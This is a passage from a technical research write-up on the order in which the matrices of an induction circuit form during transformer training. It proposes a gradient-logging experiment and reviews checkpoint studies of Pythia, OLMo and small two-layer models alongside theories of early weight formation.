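A limited literature search, which did not include public code, found no published measurements of the gradient norms of $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ as an induction circuit forms. Bietti and colleagues report recall of the stored pairs, loss and accuracy, and Muşat and colleagues plot the coordinates themselves. These measurements support parts of the theory but do not test its prediction about logged gradients.

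### A test of the order

The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues is a good place to start. Its embeddings and several of its matrices stay fixed, so the target form of each trained matrix is known before the first step. Each of their runs used a single GPU, and they have published their code. Their freezing experiment, which left out the feed-forward layer, provides suitable settings for the data, the model and SGD.

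For each matrix, the test should record the following at regular intervals:

- the ordinary gradient norm, and an estimate of the population norm from two independent batches;
- the gradient signal, and a corrected version that subtracts the average score of the wrong pairs;
- the size of the optimiser's actual update, together with the recall and strength of the pairs already stored.

The projections should be compared with those on random matrices of the same norm as the target and, as a stricter baseline, with those on shuffled targets. Shuffled targets keep the same embeddings but pair each token with another token's copy, or each position with a random earlier position. A matrix could count as having received its signal when its corrected projection exceeds the projections on 100 random matrices and 100 shuffled targets at ten successive measurements. The gradients should come from a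 separate sample of, say, 16,384 sequences, because otherwise a matrix with noisier gradients would cross this threshold later just because of the noise. If the order changes when the sample is four times larger, noise is still determining the result.

Determining when the weights have emerged requires a separate threshold, such as a mean strength of 1/2 for the wanted pairs, along with other thresholds above and below it. The analysis of $W_K^1$ should treat the first 64 positions separately from the rest because they are learned much faster.

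The main comparison has four conditions, SGD or Adam, each with zero or standard random starting weights. A second set of runs should replace each merged key-query matrix with separate factors. These runs need small random starting values instead of zeros, because if both factors started at zero, their gradients would stay zero forever. To keep the signal comparable, the experimenter can add a matrix fixed at zero to the product of the factors inside the attention score. Its gradient equals the gradient of the merged matrix, whatever the sizes of the two factors.

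Another run should freeze $W_O^2$ at random values for the first 300 steps while logging both key-query matrices, because the competing explanations predict different results in this setup.

| Hypothesis | Order in which the signals pass the baseline | Other expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down learning | $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$, $W_K^1$ from either kind of start | with $W_O^2$ frozen, both key-query norms stay above zero but neither signal passes the baseline |
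| First layer before second | $W_K^1$ before $W_K^2$ | freezing $W_K^2$ barely delays the signal for $W_K^1$ |
| Key-query matrices learn together | $W_O^2$ first, then no consistent order across seeds | freezing either key-query matrix delays the other about equally |
| Step sizes determine the learning order | top-down under both optimisers | the weights emerge top-down under SGD but not under Adam |

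Top-down dependence and the influence of step sizes can both occur, so the last row does not rule out the first. The last row separates the order in which the signals arrive from the order in which the optimiser turns them into useful weights. The slopes of 0, 1 and 3 are another check on runs that start from zero, provided the analysis removes the first head's direct path to the prediction and the first steps use plain SGD without momentum.

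Ten seeds per condition would be enough to detect a consistent order. If all six possible orders of three matrices were equally likely, the top-down order would appear in eight or more of ten runs about once in 50,000 experiments. If both orders of the two key-query matrices were equally likely, $W_K^2$ would come first in at least nine of ten runs about 1% of the time. The key-query comparison deserves the most attention because the existing evidence that $W_O^2$ comes first is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the two attention layers.

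## Order of formation in language models trained on text

Checkpoints from models trained on natural text show when each head begins to perform its role in the circuit. In the case with the most closely spaced checkpoints, previous-token attention rises before induction attention, which looks like the reverse of the top-down order.

### The phase change and its timing

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats (units of loss calculated with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. This phase change came at about the same point in models of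 very different sizes. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, never learned much from their context.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, several kinds of specialised heads appeared after similar numbers of training tokens. But all Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, and later work showed that these settings largely determine when induction heads form.

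Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch and context size. They used the prefix-matching score, which is a head's average attention, on a random sequence repeated twice, from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They fitted straight-line segments to the curve of this score and took the first bend as the emergence point. For a batch of B sequences of C tokens, the number of updates before that point is approximately

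$$U\approx\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size was not a significant predictor. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore reflects particular training settings and does not hold for all transformers.

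The effect of context length seems to contradict the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which doubling the number of pairs in the context quadruples the emergence time. In text, the formula implies that doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed by 16%, even if one halves the batch size to keep the number of tokens per update the same. A likely reason for the difference is that the theoretical task has one query at the end of each sequence, while a language model predicts every token. A long text also contains short contexts at its beginning, where an untrained head spreads its attention over only a few positions, and more repeated pairs further on.

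Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. More repetition made the score rise more steeply after its onset. According to Musat and colleagues' 2026 theorem on burstiness, each extra copy adds to the circuit's gradient, so the onset should also come earlier. It did, but the shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

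These results say when the circuit forms, not in what order its parts form, because the prefix-matching score covers only the induction head.

### Stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked both kinds of head. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. A plateau in its curve marks the boundary between two stages.

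| Training steps | Changes in predictions | Changes in the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | the model learns which token usually follows which | none reported |
| 900–6,500 | it learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use positions | some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 6,500–8,500 | no distinct change reported | previous-token scores rise in the two first-layer heads that later join the circuit |
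| 8,500–17,000 | loss falls late in the context relative to early in it | previous-token scores keep rising, and prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads |

The previous-token score is the attention that the last token of a random sequence gives to the token before it. The paper's appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is probably a mistake in the description, since the usual target is the token after that copy.

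The learning coefficient showed the same first four stages for all five random seeds. The stage boundaries come from that coefficient, not the attention scores, so they indicate only roughly when each head emerged.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) studied the same two-layer model and found that its two induction heads, both in the same layer, developed at different times. Whether one layer forms before another therefore depends on which heads one compares.

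Behaviour tends to change slightly later than attention. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at copying a repeated token rose a little after the prefix-matching score. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used frequent checkpoints of a small transformer to estimate how strongly the losses on different tokens varied together under small changes to the weights. The losses on matching tokens in repeated segments started to vary together more strongly just after the induction scores began to rise.

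### Why previous-token attention can rise first

Comparing attention with attention, rather than with the theory's coordinates, removes part of the conflict with the theory. In the numerical solution of Muşat and colleagues' equations for n = 16, the second-layer coordinate β emerges well before the first-layer coordinate α, but the attention they produce changes first in the first layer. The first layer's attention to the right item doubles from its starting value by about time 510, and the second layer's attention to the right label doubles at about 615.

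The second head can match only as much of the item as the first head has retrieved, so a top-down order in the weights produces a bottom-up order in the attention scores. The two onsets differ by a factor of 1.2 in the equations and by about 1.3 in the language model, if the onsets are taken to be steps 6,500 and 8,500. The delay between the two kinds of head is therefore roughly what the top-down theory predicts.

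One measurement by Hoogland and colleagues looks at the weights themselves. The K-composition score compares the second-layer key-query matrix $W_K^2$ with $\Phi_1=W_O^1W_V^1$, the matrix that a first-layer head applies to what it retrieves:

$$\frac{\lVert W_K^2\,\Phi_1\rVert}{\lVert W_K^2\rVert\,\lVert\Phi_1\rVert}.$$

The score is high if the first head writes in directions that the second head's keys read. For unrelated matrices in the model's 256 dimensions, it would be about 0.06. It began to rise for the circuit's heads between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention scores rose clearly. This is consistent with the second layer learning to match before the first layer has focused. But a change in either matrix can raise the score, and, like a gradient norm, it does not measure whether the second head matches each token with its own copy.

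The theory is less able to explain what happens soon after step 900, when the model starts to use positions and some first-layer heads begin attending to the previous token. The circuit doesn't work yet, so something else must make previous-token attention useful.

Common phrases are an obvious candidate. After "of", the next token is hard to guess, but after "United States of" it is probably "America". A first-layer head that retrieves the previous token can add this information straight to the prediction through the residual stream. To see what gradient this produces, let

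$$f_s=\sum_k\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k)\big)\,w_U(k)^\top\Phi_1x_s .$$

This is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct token y would rise if the head's output moved towards what it retrieves from position s. If $a_{ts}$ is the head's attention from position t to position s, then through this direct path the log-probability changes with the attention score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\log\hat p(y)}{\partial\,\text{score}(t,s)}=a_{ts}\,(f_s-\bar f),$$

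where $\bar f$ is the average of $f_s$ weighted by attention. The expression contains no second-layer matrix. If the previous token predicts the next one better than the rest of the context does, the first layer learns to attend to it, whatever the second layer has learned.

The direct route also has a large initial advantage. At position 500, an untrained head gives the previous token 1/500 of its attention, so the direct signal includes one factor of 1/500. The signal through the induction circuit includes two such factors, one from each layer, as well as the strengths of the second layer's matching and output. Even if those strengths were already 1, the signal from each prediction would be about 500 times weaker than the direct signal.

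The simplified models of Bietti, Muşat and their colleagues exclude this route or make it negligible. Wang and colleagues' 2024 theory includes a similar effect, since learning a 4-gram rule trains the first layer to copy before the induction head forms.

Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model is the best available test. It has no second layer to send a signal back, yet it began to use positions and to improve on common three- and four-token sequences at step 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model. So the early use of positions does not depend on an induction circuit. The published curves for this model show its losses and n-gram scores but not its attention, so they do not establish whether its heads attended to the previous token in particular. Attention to several recent tokens could also help with common phrases.

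It is also uncertain how much this early training contributes to the circuit. The two first-layer heads that later joined it showed their main rise after step 6,500, so different heads may have first learned common phrases. In that case, the circuit's own previous-token heads could still have formed only after receiving a signal from the second layer. A direct test would be to subtract the first layer's output from the final prediction throughout training, but still pass that output to the second layer. If previous-token attention still rose early, common phrases could not explain the rise.

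### Public checkpoints of larger models

The checkpoints of larger models are usually too far apart to establish the order. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only part of the network. Xu measured selectivity, a head's attention to the target position divided by its attention to other positions. For each milestone, the table gives the last checkpoint before it and the first one after it, in billions of training tokens.

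| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 induction heads with selectivity of 50 or more | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | before 20 |
| at least 30 previous-token heads with selectivity of 30 or more | 1.1–6.3 | 52–117 | before 20 |

Pythia reaches both milestones in the same interval, and OLMoE had passed both by its first public checkpoint. Only OLMo reaches them at different times, with the induction heads first. The two milestones are not comparable, so this is not clear evidence for the top-down order. The later one shows when previous-token attention became widespread, but a circuit may need only one or two previous-token heads, and OLMo could have had those long before it had 30.

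A separate set of Xu's measurements shows that Pythia's first strong induction head formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. No head had reached an induction selectivity of 50 by step 512 (1.1 billion tokens), but the most selective head had reached 125 by step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the start of the rise at 0.8 billion tokens, which is compatible with this interval. OLMo's first public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens, so its transition may already have been over by then.

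The output of one induction head in Pythia became more varied well before the head attended to the right position. Xu computed the participation ratio of each head's output, which is roughly the number of dimensions the output uses across 2,000 test sequences. In the induction head that was strongest at the end of training, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's induction selectivity was still below 1. Changes in the embeddings, the value matrix or the attention could each have this effect, so the result does not show which matrix learned first.

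Xu also found that the set of induction heads changes during training. In each model, of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Two early heads in OLMoE had selectivities of 165 and 156 at its first checkpoint but fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Tracing only the final heads backwards can miss the heads that first formed the circuit and so date it too late. Comparing the two layers therefore requires screening every head at every checkpoint.

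Even with dense checkpoints, attention scores would show the result of many gradient steps rather than the gradients. A previous-token head that forms at step 7,000 could have received a weak gradient signal from step 100 onward, or a strong one only from step 6,900.

### Early gradients on real text

Im and colleagues address the gradients more directly, with a theory that predicts the early weights from the statistics of the training text. When all weights start at zero, only the output matrix changes at the first step. The value matrices first change at the second step, and the key-query matrices and position weights at the third. These steps are the same in every layer, so the first layer's key-query matrix can start changing before the second layer's has changed, as the direct route through common phrases would suggest.

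While the weights are small, the leading term of each matrix has a closed form. Let P(i) be the frequency of token i in the text and P(j | i) the probability that j follows it. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the output matrix after s steps of size η is approximately sη times

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\Big(P(j\mid i)-\tfrac1V\Big).$$

The matrix is a table of which token follows which. The entry for tokens i and j is positive if j follows i more often than it would by chance. The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues also learned such statistics first.

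The value matrices combine $\bar B$ with a second table, $\bar\Phi$, which records how often one token appears anywhere before another. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, $\bar\Phi$ links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "water". The product $\bar B^\top\bar B$ gives a third table, which groups tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad". The key-query matrices combine all three tables, so that a token attends to earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. Their gradient contains the output matrix multiplied by a value matrix, so they grow more slowly than either matrix.

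The position weights matter most for the previous-token head. Each layer has one position weight for each distance, and the weight's leading term sums how useful the tokens at that distance are for predicting the next token. If the nearest tokens are the most useful, attention shifts towards them before any induction circuit exists. But the leading term is the same in every layer, so it can't explain why previous-token heads form in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

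To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a step size of 0.005, the cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights stayed at or above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem guarantees its approximation for only about five steps. At ten times that step size, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two matrices and ignores their size, so these results confirm what the matrices store but don't show how fast each one grows.

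Im and colleagues took the model trained with larger steps, removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time, and measured the loss again. The results give some evidence about size.

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5.349 |
| key-query matrix, first / second / third layer | 5.350 / 5.352 / 5.361 |
| value matrix, first / second / third layer | 6.192 / 6.526 / 6.520 |
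| output matrix | 8.287 |

The output matrix had the largest effect on the loss and the key-query matrices had almost none, as the theory predicts for an early stage of training. Among the key-query matrices, the effect was largest in the last layer and smallest in the first. This agrees with a top-down order, but the differences are at most 0.011 nats, and a later layer could affect the loss more without having learned earlier.

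Im and colleagues also compared their formulas with Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer. Its weights don't act on individual words directly, so they computed a table of which tokens each layer's attention relates to one another and compared its covariance with the one the theory predicts. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer except the first. The agreement later weakened, starting with the earlier layers. Among the single heads they examined in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 2 took the longest to resemble the prediction.

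Earlier layers seem to lag in a real language model too, but the comparison covers general associations between tokens rather than the specific pairs that an induction circuit needs. A covariance also stays the same if every entry of the table changes sign, so the comparison cannot distinguish attention that gives related tokens more weight from attention that gives them less. Projecting Pythia's early weight changes onto the circuit's pairs would test the order of the key-query matrices more directly than any published comparison.
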